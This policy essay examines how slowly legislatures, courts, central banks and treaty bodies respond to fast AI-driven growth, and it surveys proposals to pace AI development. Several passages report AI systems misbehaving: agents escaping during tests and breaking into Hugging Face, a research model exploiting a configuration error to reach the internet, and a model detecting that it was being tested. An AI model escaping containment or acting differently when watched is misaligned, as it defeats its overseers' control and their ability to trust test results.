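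Using several independent suppliers makes it harder for one company to build a hidden loyalty into all the AI a government uses. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under federal purchasing rules from the same year, civilian agencies should avoid depending on one AI supplier. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses its requests. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and soon reached an agreement with OpenAI.

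Governments have made some progress in getting companies to disclose what AI systems are told to do. Under a US executive order of July 2025, companies that sell language models to federal agencies can show that they are open about ideological bias by disclosing the models' standing instructions. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send the EU's AI Office a description of how each model should behave. Neither measure requires companies to make this information public. Written instructions also wouldn't reveal a loyalty that someone had secretly trained into a model, so outside experts would have to test the model itself.

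Legislatures can refuse to pay for automated forces. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, and a 2021 California law requires local elected bodies to approve police use of military equipment, including drones and ground robots. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police robots use deadly force in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. This is probably the closest example of the safeguard working. The safeguard would be weaker against a national government that had already bought the machines and could run them cheaply.

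Protected ownership would give citizens an income that did not depend on the government's goodwill. No country has given its people large, inalienable stakes in AI. A promise of dividends can be weak. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's oil fund, but its Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that residents have no automatic right to the yearly payment. Shares in each citizen's own name would be harder to take away, as long as the courts could still make the police respect that ownership.

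## Which institutions would react too late

Most of these safeguards require new laws, and a law can be out of date by the time it passes. Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Some rules cover products that nobody uses any more, and newer products are left unregulated. This already happens in an economy growing at 3% a year, and explosive growth would make each month of delay matter much more.

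### The arithmetic of delay

A government's response has four stages. Somebody notices a problem, somebody with authority decides what to do, officials carry out the decision, and the measure takes effect. Suppose a country wants to tax data centres. Statisticians might need six months to see how fast the data centres are growing. Parliament might debate the tax for a year, the tax office might need another year to write the rules and train auditors, and the first payments might arrive six months after that.

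If an activity doubles every *d* years and the four stages together take *L* years, the activity grows by this factor before the measure takes effect:

2^(*L*/*d*)

The tax takes three years to bring in its first payments. By then, data centres that doubled every year would be eight times as large. At 30% growth a year they would be 2.2 times as large, and at 3% they would be 9% larger. Saving a month at any stage shortens the delay equally. If Parliament passed the tax in a day, data centres that doubled every year would still grow fourfold before the first payments arrived.

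The formula treats the delay as fixed, but queues can make it longer. Suppose a patent office can examine exactly as many applications as it receives today. If it received two, four and eight times today's number in the next three years and hired nobody, it would have a backlog of 11 years' work.

The formula also assumes that the activity continues until the government acts. That holds when a company can release a new AI model without permission. But a factory that needs a grid connection has to wait for one, so a slow grid operator delays growth rather than reacting to it too late.

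### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law so far. The table combines dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the European Parliament's history of the law, *Artificial intelligence act*. The last column shows how much an activity that doubled every year would have grown since the proposal.

| Date | Step | Growth since the proposal |
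|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | None |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on its main content | 6-fold |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 10-fold |
| August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models must comply | 19-fold |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 39-fold |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing apply | 98-fold |
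| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply | 156-fold |

The EU took more than three years to decide on the AI Act, and the technology changed during that time. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Commission's 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" once. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The member states' version of December 2022 already covered general-purpose AI (systems that people can use for many different tasks), but Parliament was still working on its own version. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*, a committee postponed its vote, planned for 26 April 2023, so that it could reconsider its text. Parliament adopted its position in June.

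The change of plan took only weeks because the law was still a draft. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have had to amend a finished law.

The Act has also been slow to take effect. Companies need technical standards to know how to comply with the high-risk rules, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. The European Commission gave this as its reason for postponing the rules, which were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring in August 2026. The law firm CMS adds that member states were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November 2026, though the official timetable called for the forum to be in place by August 2025.

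The EU passed the postponement quickly. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated it from a larger package of changes to pass it before the original deadline. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline.

The same amending law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, and that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta that day about apps on their services that make such images. The EU can legislate within about a year when the issue is narrow and few people openly oppose the rule.

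### The first test of the new powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of the most advanced AI models, test the models, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it describes informal talks with companies as its first choice. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

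OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

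It is also unclear whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the dispute. Both articles call the October requests an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had only asked for information. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

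If they do, about half a year will have passed since the Hugging Face attack. An activity that doubled every year would have grown by about 40% in that time, which is a lot, but far less than the 39-fold growth during the five years it took to create the powers.

### What emergency speed costs

In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a COVID-19 relief law, and President Trump signed it 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Within two weeks the Treasury had made more than 81 million payments directly into bank accounts, totaling $147 billion, Federal News Network reports. By 12 June banks had lent small businesses another $512 billion under a government guarantee, according to *Covid-19* (2020), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

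Almost everyone agreed that there was an emergency, and the Senate passed the law without a single vote against it. The government also already had a way to distribute the money. The tax office had most people's incomes and many people's bank details on file, and it reused procedures from the 2008 stimulus payments. Banks processed the business loans, and borrowers certified their own eligibility. The government did not start screening loan applications before approval until January 2021.

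These shortcuts caused many of the errors. The Fiscal Times' *US Sent $1.4 Billion to Dead People for Coronavirus Stimulus* explains that the 2008 procedures did not include a check against death records, so almost 1.1 million payments went to people who had died. Officials had raised the problem before Congress passed the law, but the tax office's lawyers thought the office had no authority to refuse payment to anyone who had filed a 2019 tax return. Payments to the dead were about half a percent of the money, and the government had recovered more than half of that by April 2021.

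The delivery of unemployment benefits went much worse. Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) reports that the states' old computers could not calculate a different supplement for each worker. Congress therefore gave every recipient an extra $600 a week, which left some low-paid workers better off unemployed. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15% of all benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023. The Labor Department considers this estimate too high. States had recovered $1.2 billion by May 2023, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).

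The flat payments mostly required a list of people and somewhere to send the money, whereas unemployment benefits required officials to check, for millions of applicants at once, that each one existed and had lost a job. A government that had to replace wages quickly would do better with flat payments.

Congress was much slower to prepare for the next emergency. In December 2020 it required officials to share the full death records with the Treasury, but only starting three years later. GAO has also designed a formula that would automatically increase federal health funding for the states in a recession, but Congress had still not adopted it as of February 2026.

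Emergency laws are also better suited to spending money than to restricting a profitable activity. Nobody loses immediately when a government borrows to send out cheques, but a limit on data centres or robots has opponents from the first day, and they have an incentive to deny that there is an emergency.

### Where other institutions lose time

Statistical agencies are responsible for **noticing** that growth has sped up. Every five years, the US Census Bureau surveys what industries buy from one another, and the detailed tables take years more to build. In August 2026, Binder still had to use tables that described 2017. If the economy had doubled every year since then, it would have become more than 350 times as large. Broader figures come sooner. The first estimate of GDP, for example, appears about a month after each quarter. But early figures can be badly wrong. In September 2025, the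 Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overstated the number of American jobs that March by 911,000.

Courts often learn of a problem only when someone sues. A civil case that goes to trial in US federal court takes roughly three years, and the government's case against Google took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies. Judges can act much faster when they only have to stop something. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after it began.

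Institutions take longest to decide when every country must agree. The United Nations began to discuss a treaty on wildlife in the high seas in 2004, and it entered into force in January 2026. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's main forum for arms control, has not produced a treaty since 1996. The Outer Space Treaty was an exception. The United States and the Soviet Union presented drafts in June 1966, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text that December. At the time, only those two countries could have reached the Moon, and neither knew which would get there first.

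Patent offices decide faster but would face far more applications because of automated researchers. The US office takes a little over two years on average, and it normally keeps applications secret for the first 18 months. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, those 18 months would bring 15 years of progress at today's pace. A company could build a factory around an invention without knowing that a competitor had already applied to patent it.

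The main problem for grid operators and armies is carrying out decisions. *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024) found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from its request for a grid connection, compared with less than two years in 2008. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office calculated that major US weapons programmes took almost 12 years to deliver a first usable version. Armies can move faster in wartime. Ukrainian officials say their country made a few thousand drones in 2022 and about two million in 2024.

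Pension reforms are the slowest to take effect. In 1983 Congress decided to raise the full retirement age from 65 to 67, and the first people fully subject to the change will turn 67 in 2027. Congress delayed the change to give workers time to plan, but automation could alter their prospects long before such a reform was complete.

Central banks can decide quickly, but their decisions take effect slowly. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its interest rate almost to zero in two steps 12 days apart. But Tomáš Havránek and Marek Rusnák's *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy* (2013) combined 67 studies and found that a change in interest rates takes 29 months on average to have its full effect on prices. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than fivefold in that time.

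The Federal Reserve could also misjudge the right interest rate. Its officials expect a long-run rate of about 3%, which would be far too low if investors could earn 30% or more from new factories. They were slow to recognise a smaller change in 2021, when inflation reached 5% in May but they didn't raise rates until the following March. American law requires them to aim for both stable prices and high employment. If automation caused unemployment during an investment boom, they would need higher rates to keep prices stable but lower rates to support employment, although cheap credit might only help companies buy more robots.

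### Ranking the institutions

The table runs from the least to the best prepared for explosive growth. Most of the figures are American or European.

| Institution | Delay | Information | Legal mandate | Dependence on what automation erodes | Reversing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Treaty bodies for space and arms | 6 months to over 20 years | What states choose to reveal | Only what states accept | A stable balance of power | Very hard after a war or a permanent claim |
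| 2. Legislatures | 16 days in an emergency, 5 years for the AI Act | Often late, and partly from companies | Very broad | Taxes on wages, voters' influence | Possible, but new owners resist |
| 3. Wage-funded pensions and insurance | Up to 44 years for a reform | Good wage records | Fixed by law | Almost all their income | Money can be repaid, hardship cannot be undone |
| 4. Military procurement | Almost 12 years | Poor on rivals' weapons | Broad, within a budget | Soldiers who can refuse orders | Hard once rivals have armed in response |
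| 5. Courts | 55 days to 5 years | What the parties present | Only cases that someone brings | Officials who enforce rulings | Appeals help, but not a bankrupt competitor |
| 6. Statistical agencies | 1 month to over 8 years | Good but old | They measure, others act | Surveys built around jobs | Easy to revise |
| 7. Grid and planning authorities | Almost 5 years | Poor on which projects are real | Strong, because builders must wait | Little | Easy to approve later, hard to close |
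| 8. Patent offices | Over 2 years | Poor on secret inventions | Narrow | Human inventors and examiners | Courts can cancel a patent |
| 9. Central banks | Days to decide, 29 months to work | Monthly figures | Prices, and sometimes jobs | The link between spending and jobs | They can change rates again |
| 10. Tax and benefit offices | 2 weeks for flat payments | Good on people who file returns | They need a law first | Wage records | Small errors in flat payments, large fraud in complex ones |

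An institution's rank depends on how long it takes to act and on what can happen in the meantime. Grid authorities rank below courts, even though grid connections take longer than many lawsuits, because new factories have to wait to be connected. Statistical agencies rank in the middle because they can correct a wrong number, but a government that has acted on it may not be able to undo the result.

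Treaty bodies come first because no other institution can do their work. A country can replace a slow pension office on its own, but it can't make rules for other countries in space. The leading country can also refuse to sign a treaty, and it has more reason to refuse as its lead grows. Countries negotiated the Outer Space Treaty and New START quickly, but the two strongest countries wanted both agreements.

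Legislatures rank second because they can act within weeks on almost anything when frightened. But they are badly prepared for problems that grow without a sudden shock, such as the gradual concentration of ownership. By the time voters were alarmed, the owners might be able to block a remedy. There is a good case for ranking legislatures first, because nearly every other institution in a country gets its powers and money from them, so their delays add to everyone else's.

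Wage-funded social insurance would probably be the first to run out of money. Social Security, the American public pension system, gets about nine tenths of its income from payroll taxes. In 2024 it collected about $1.3 trillion from these taxes, spent about $1.5 trillion and had reserves of $2.7 trillion. If wages suddenly halved and benefits stayed the same, the reserves would last less than four years. After that, Social Security could pay only as much as it collected, unless Congress changed the law.

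Falling wages would also reduce new pensions directly. The American formula adjusts a worker's past earnings using the national average wage in the year the worker turns 60. Someone who turned 60 just after wages collapsed would receive a smaller pension for life than an otherwise identical person a year older.

The Minneapolis Fed points out that unemployment insurance works best for people with steady careers who are briefly out of work. In 2019, only about 28% of unemployed Americans received regular benefits. Young people who never found a job would usually get nothing.

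Even so, social insurance is easier to rescue than the two institutions discussed above. The fall in payroll taxes would show up within months, staff already know whom to pay, and a legislature could add money from other taxes, which the economy could afford if explosive growth had begun.

### Where the order would change

Denmark and New Zealand pay their basic pensions out of general taxes, so falling wages would threaten those pensions less directly. Sweden's pensions adjust automatically when the system's finances worsen, and they fell by 3% in 2010 after the financial crisis. This avoids a political delay but makes pensioners bear the loss. The greater problem in many poor countries is the lack of any system. The International Labour Organization estimates that almost half of the world's people have no social protection. A tax office that has never recorded most of the population could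 not pay people within two weeks either, so benefit offices in those countries belong near the top of the list.

Legislatures also differ in how fast they can act. The British Parliament passed its main pandemic law in six days in March 2020, because a government with a majority can push a law through both houses. To pass a law, the EU normally needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member states. An authoritarian government can act faster than either but may be worse at noticing problems. China kept its strict pandemic controls until December 2022, then dropped most of them within weeks, when many of its oldest citizens were still not fully vaccinated.

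The speed of growth matters even more than the country. An activity growing at 30% a year expands by 69% during a two-year patent examination and 2.2-fold during a three-year lawsuit. Courts and patent offices would struggle but might cope, while weapons programmes, pension reforms and most treaties would still be far too slow. If output doubled every month, even central banks would react too late. The Federal Reserve normally meets eight times a year, so the economy would almost triple between meetings. The differences between human institutions would then hardly matter, because only rules that took effect automatically could keep up.

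### When delay protects

Slow institutions can prevent serious mistakes. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and Congress did not end this until 2015. If legislators had taken a year, they might have written narrower powers. Delay also helped the EU's AI Act, since a version finished in 2022 would have contained almost nothing about models like ChatGPT.

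Haste also helps organised interests, because few people have time to read a bill before it passes. The CARES Act included a tax break for business losses. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that people with incomes above $1 million would receive about 82% of its benefit in 2020.

These arguments are strong when a government is about to do something it could not easily undo, and when the problem will not become much harder while it waits. A legislature should not hurry to give a president permanent command of automated police because of one frightening incident. It can wait more safely if the activity needs a permit, since nothing irreversible happens before the permit is granted.

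Delaying a decision offers much less protection when the activity continues in the meantime. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, which would be too slow. If a government waited two years for better evidence about an activity that doubled every year, that evidence would describe an activity a quarter of the size of the one the government then had to control.

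Waiting does not reliably protect against capture either. If an industry spent a constant share of its revenue on lobbying and its revenue doubled every year, its lobbying budget would be eight times as large after three years. A legislature that acted slowly would therefore face a stronger lobby than one that acted quickly.

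## What to settle in advance, and whether to slow down

A government that waits has less time to act, but it may get better advice. If AI becomes much better than people at law and economics, it might draft a better tax code in an afternoon than today's experts could write in five years. Later decision-makers would also know things that nobody knows now, such as how fast wages were falling and which countries were ahead.

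Waiting is therefore sometimes right. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of hiring more people to search for new drugs. If AI will soon search much faster than people can, the extra hires would help only until that AI arrives. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology, because they expect nanotechnology to arrive late in a technology explosion.

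Some people would leave every problem to future AI except that of keeping AI under control. They reason that no other plan will matter if superintelligence escapes human control, and that it can solve the remaining problems if it doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. A much better AI might exist a year later, but the group would control it, so nobody else could use it to restore the old government.

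Other solutions take years to put in place, even with good advice. Countries have to negotiate treaties, and people need time to learn enough to judge what an AI adviser tells them. Presidents and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so voters and boards may already be choosing who will make the later decisions. Officials might also ignore good advice. They often choose human advisers for loyalty, and they could choose AI advisers that flatter them.

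### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries compete for all the resources AI will make available, and the winner will take everything. Each country values a share of the resources at the square root of its size, because the first tenth is worth more to it than the last. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A country whose chance of winning is *p* will accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*².

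| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Smallest share its rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | About 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Nothing |

Once it is clear who will win, the winner has nothing to gain from sharing. An agreement also requires both countries to judge their chances realistically. If each believed it had a 75% chance of winning, each would demand at least 56%, and no division could satisfy both.

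The winner could also break its promise, just as a rising state could. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI could help make such promises credible. Until it can, an agreement would be more reliable if the countries carried out part of it early.

The same reasoning applies inside a country. Almost all Americans would probably agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist new limits.

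### What can wait and what cannot

These arguments suggest that a government should start now if its chance to act will disappear before it could receive better advice and act on it. It should also consider how harmful an early decision would be if explosive growth never came.

The rate in a **tax reform** can be left until later, because creating a tax can take much longer than changing its rate. Australia's government proposed a national consumption tax in August 1998 and first collected it in July 2000. Britain's government, which already had such a tax, announced a lower rate in November 2008 and introduced it a week later. The United States could set up a national consumption tax now at a rate of 1%, which would raise at most about $200 billion a year, and leave the eventual rate to a later Congress. If growth stayed normal, the country would have an ordinary tax and some extra paperwork.

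Talks on a **treaty on space resources** should start sooner, because they can take many years and countries' uncertainty about who will lead may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that governments would probably make major new agreements on space by about 2027. The last comparable treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a bad rule could last into an industrial explosion. Negotiators could agree now on a limit to each country's holdings and leave the division of other star systems until much later.

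Countries that will not accept such limits today might accept them for a future they consider unlikely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that take effect only if an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. But the second condition could be met before anyone has mined anything in space. The Space Foundation, an American nonprofit, put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, already more than half a percent of world output, and that figure includes satellite television and navigation. A threshold based on the energy or material that countries collect in space would be more suitable.

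**Rules for automated forces** are the most urgent of the three, because the danger comes early and whoever commanded such forces could later block any limit on them. Legislatures should decide now who may give the machines orders and what the machines should do if an order might be illegal. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president. Its designers have to decide how sure it must be that an order breaks the Constitution before it refuses.

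Strict rules on automated forces could leave an army weaker than its rivals. Legislatures can mostly avoid this by first restricting the use of such forces against their own citizens, which does little to weaken a country's defence. They can set technical requirements for particular weapons later, when engineers know more.

### Ways to act faster

Governments can also shorten their own delays, for example by deciding in advance what they will do when a chosen measure crosses a threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a "trigger point" for recognising an intelligence explosion, such as the moment when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. Each advance may look modest by itself, so without an agreed threshold people might never accept that something serious was happening.

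If crossing the threshold brought restrictions, however, companies would try to stay below it. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and its AI does as much research as another 1,000, so the AI's share is 50%. If the company hires 500 people to approve the AI's work and counts them as researchers, the share falls to 40%, although nothing important has changed.

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different measure, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and called on other companies to do the same. This measure is harder to dispute than a survey of researchers, but it misses improvements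 from later stages of training. Companies would also have to use the same secret test texts and the same unit of text for their results to be comparable.

A legislature can delegate emergency powers to officials for a limited time, but it matters who can renew them. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. Most powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended after two years, and members of parliament voted every six months on whether to keep them. Even six months would be a long time during explosive growth, so a law could also end the powers once output had grown by a set amount.

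Emergency plans can save time if governments practise them and pay for what the exercises show is missing. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic and concluded that the country was not prepared enough. It had not acted on many of the lessons when COVID-19 arrived. A plan for a collapse in wages would need a current list of everyone to pay, a way to reach people without bank accounts and a draft law.

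Better measurement would make all of these tools more useful. Since 2013 most British employers have reported each worker's pay on or before payday. American employers generally report wages only once a quarter, which would delay any response to falling wages. Governments could also ask robot makers and data centre owners for monthly figures on what they sell and build.

AI could help officials read these figures, draft rules and answer applications. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British officials in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. They suggest relaxing purchasing rules, signing confidentiality agreements with AI companies and training staff before a crisis. Using AI would speed up the work before and after a decision, but a parliament would still need time to debate it. Ministries should also compare advice from different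 companies' models, so that one model's errors do not mislead every ministry.

### A trigger for lost wages

Replacing wages is a good use for an automatic trigger, because flat payments are quick to make and a false alarm costs only money. An American version might look like this:

- **Indicator:** average pay per adult over three months, after inflation, ignoring whatever anyone earns above $15,000 a month.
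- **Threshold:** a fall of 5% from the highest level in the previous two years.
- **Action:** the tax office pays every adult $500 a month for six months, which would cost about $800 billion.
- **Safeguard:** an independent agency certifies the figures. Congress can end the payments early by law, and they stop after six months unless it extends them.

The limit of $15,000 keeps the gains of a few very high earners from hiding everyone else's losses. Suppose 95 workers earn $4,000 a month and five earn $15,000. If automation cuts the pay of the 95 to $3,000 and raises the other five to $40,000, total pay increases by about 7%. But with the limit, the indicator falls by 21% and the payments begin.

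A deep recession would still set off the trigger even if automation had nothing to do with it, though people who had lost their jobs would need the money anyway. The trigger would also miss a slow decline. If pay fell by 2% a year, it would never be more than about 4% below its level of two years earlier, even after it had halved.

Indicators can also fail for reasons their designers did not expect. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The indicator crossed that threshold in July 2024, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work.

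Employers could hardly manipulate pay across a country, but a government might manipulate the statistics. It could press for a bad figure if it wanted to send out money before an election, or change the measure of inflation to avoid paying. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak job figures. It would be safer to require two independent bodies to calculate the indicator and publish their methods in advance.

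### Whether to slow growth itself

If data centres doubled every two years instead of every year, they would grow less than threefold during a three-year delay, rather than eightfold. Halving the speed of growth helps as much as halving every delay in government, and also gives people time to deal with unforeseen problems.

Most proposals would slow the development of better AI rather than the construction of factories. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that people could keep using today's models. But if existing AI could already run mines and factories, stopping the development of new models would not stop an industrial explosion. A slowdown in AI would therefore delay the explosion most if it happened before full automation. After that, governments would have to limit robots, chips or energy.

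MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to slow an intelligence explosion. A country with a large lead could pause during the most dangerous period, and its rivals might let it keep that lead if it credibly promised them a share of the benefits. Governments could require safety tests that would be worth having even if they didn't slow development. Developers could also speed up progress in AI software now, leaving fewer improvements for automated researchers to find all at once. That might lower the peak speed of change, but it would also make every problem arrive sooner, and for governments that are not ready, this drawback outweighs the benefit.

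One objection to slowing down is that rivals would continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* replies that an American slowdown would also slow China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that America's advantage in computing power alone should put it about 13 months ahead of China, and that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by training on American models' output. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to train on its output.

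ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China and probably stay ahead. However, there is little evidence on how much Chinese companies gain by copying American advances, and limits on American computing power would use up part of the lead. The argument supports a slowdown of months better than one of several years, because Chinese companies would eventually run out of advances to copy and have to rely on their own. It does not apply to robot factories, where China is already ahead.

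Another objection is that a slowdown would delay the benefits of AI. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) answers that most companies barely use the AI they have. In a survey it cites, 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, but use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every business function. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours that August.

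This answer is good for office work but weaker for medicine. About 60 million people die every year. If better AI would soon find cures for many of their diseases, even a short delay would mean many more deaths. Slowing down is justified only if the extra time makes a disaster much less likely, so before a government asks for a pause, it should decide how it will use the time.

Enforcing a slowdown could also concentrate power. Whoever inspects data centres and forbids certain training runs could favour friendly companies or exempt the government's own projects. A law can reduce this danger by covering only the largest training runs, setting an end date and letting courts review each decision. Outside inspectors would also need access to government data centres, because otherwise a slowdown could leave the government with the only AI that was still improving. But an unrestricted race could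 also leave one company or country in control.

### What companies and the White House tried in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

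Amodei went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The National, he argued that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and that developers should slow down enough for safety research and independent testing to catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordinating the speed of progress between companies and finally between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the evaluators.

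Altman agreed that companies should pace their progress and promised that OpenAI would also accept evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump said he would never "stifle" AI. On 30 November Amodei published a plan for a "speed limit" on AI. By then OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as thezvi notes.

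Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the leaders of AI companies keep racing partly because none of them trusts the others with very powerful AI. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to Rodriguez.

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. In August it paused its largest planned training run to improve security and test its Astra model. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. The testers said they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it.

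OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had blocked internet access and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environment. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in its internal systems but had not verified the repairs by late October.

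These pauses show that a company can stop training at short notice. But OpenAI stopped to repair its own security and chose when to start again. Neither pause tested whether companies would slow down to give institutions time to catch up when nothing had gone wrong.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page text provides for four layers of control:

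- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a standard way to test models. A company could therefore choose an undemanding auditor and still comply. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The signatories did agree to develop common standards, which could later become law.

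The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January. The deadlines will make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but there is still no penalty for missing them.

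Trump also created an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, which means by around the beginning of February 2027.

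Clayton says Trump asked the group to secure America's lead, and that "the risk of not being first is high". Slowing down is not one of the group's aims. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the group will leave managing risks mainly to industry. The group will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. That could improve the government's information about AI, but Congress would have to create any new automatic trigger or temporary power to limit training.
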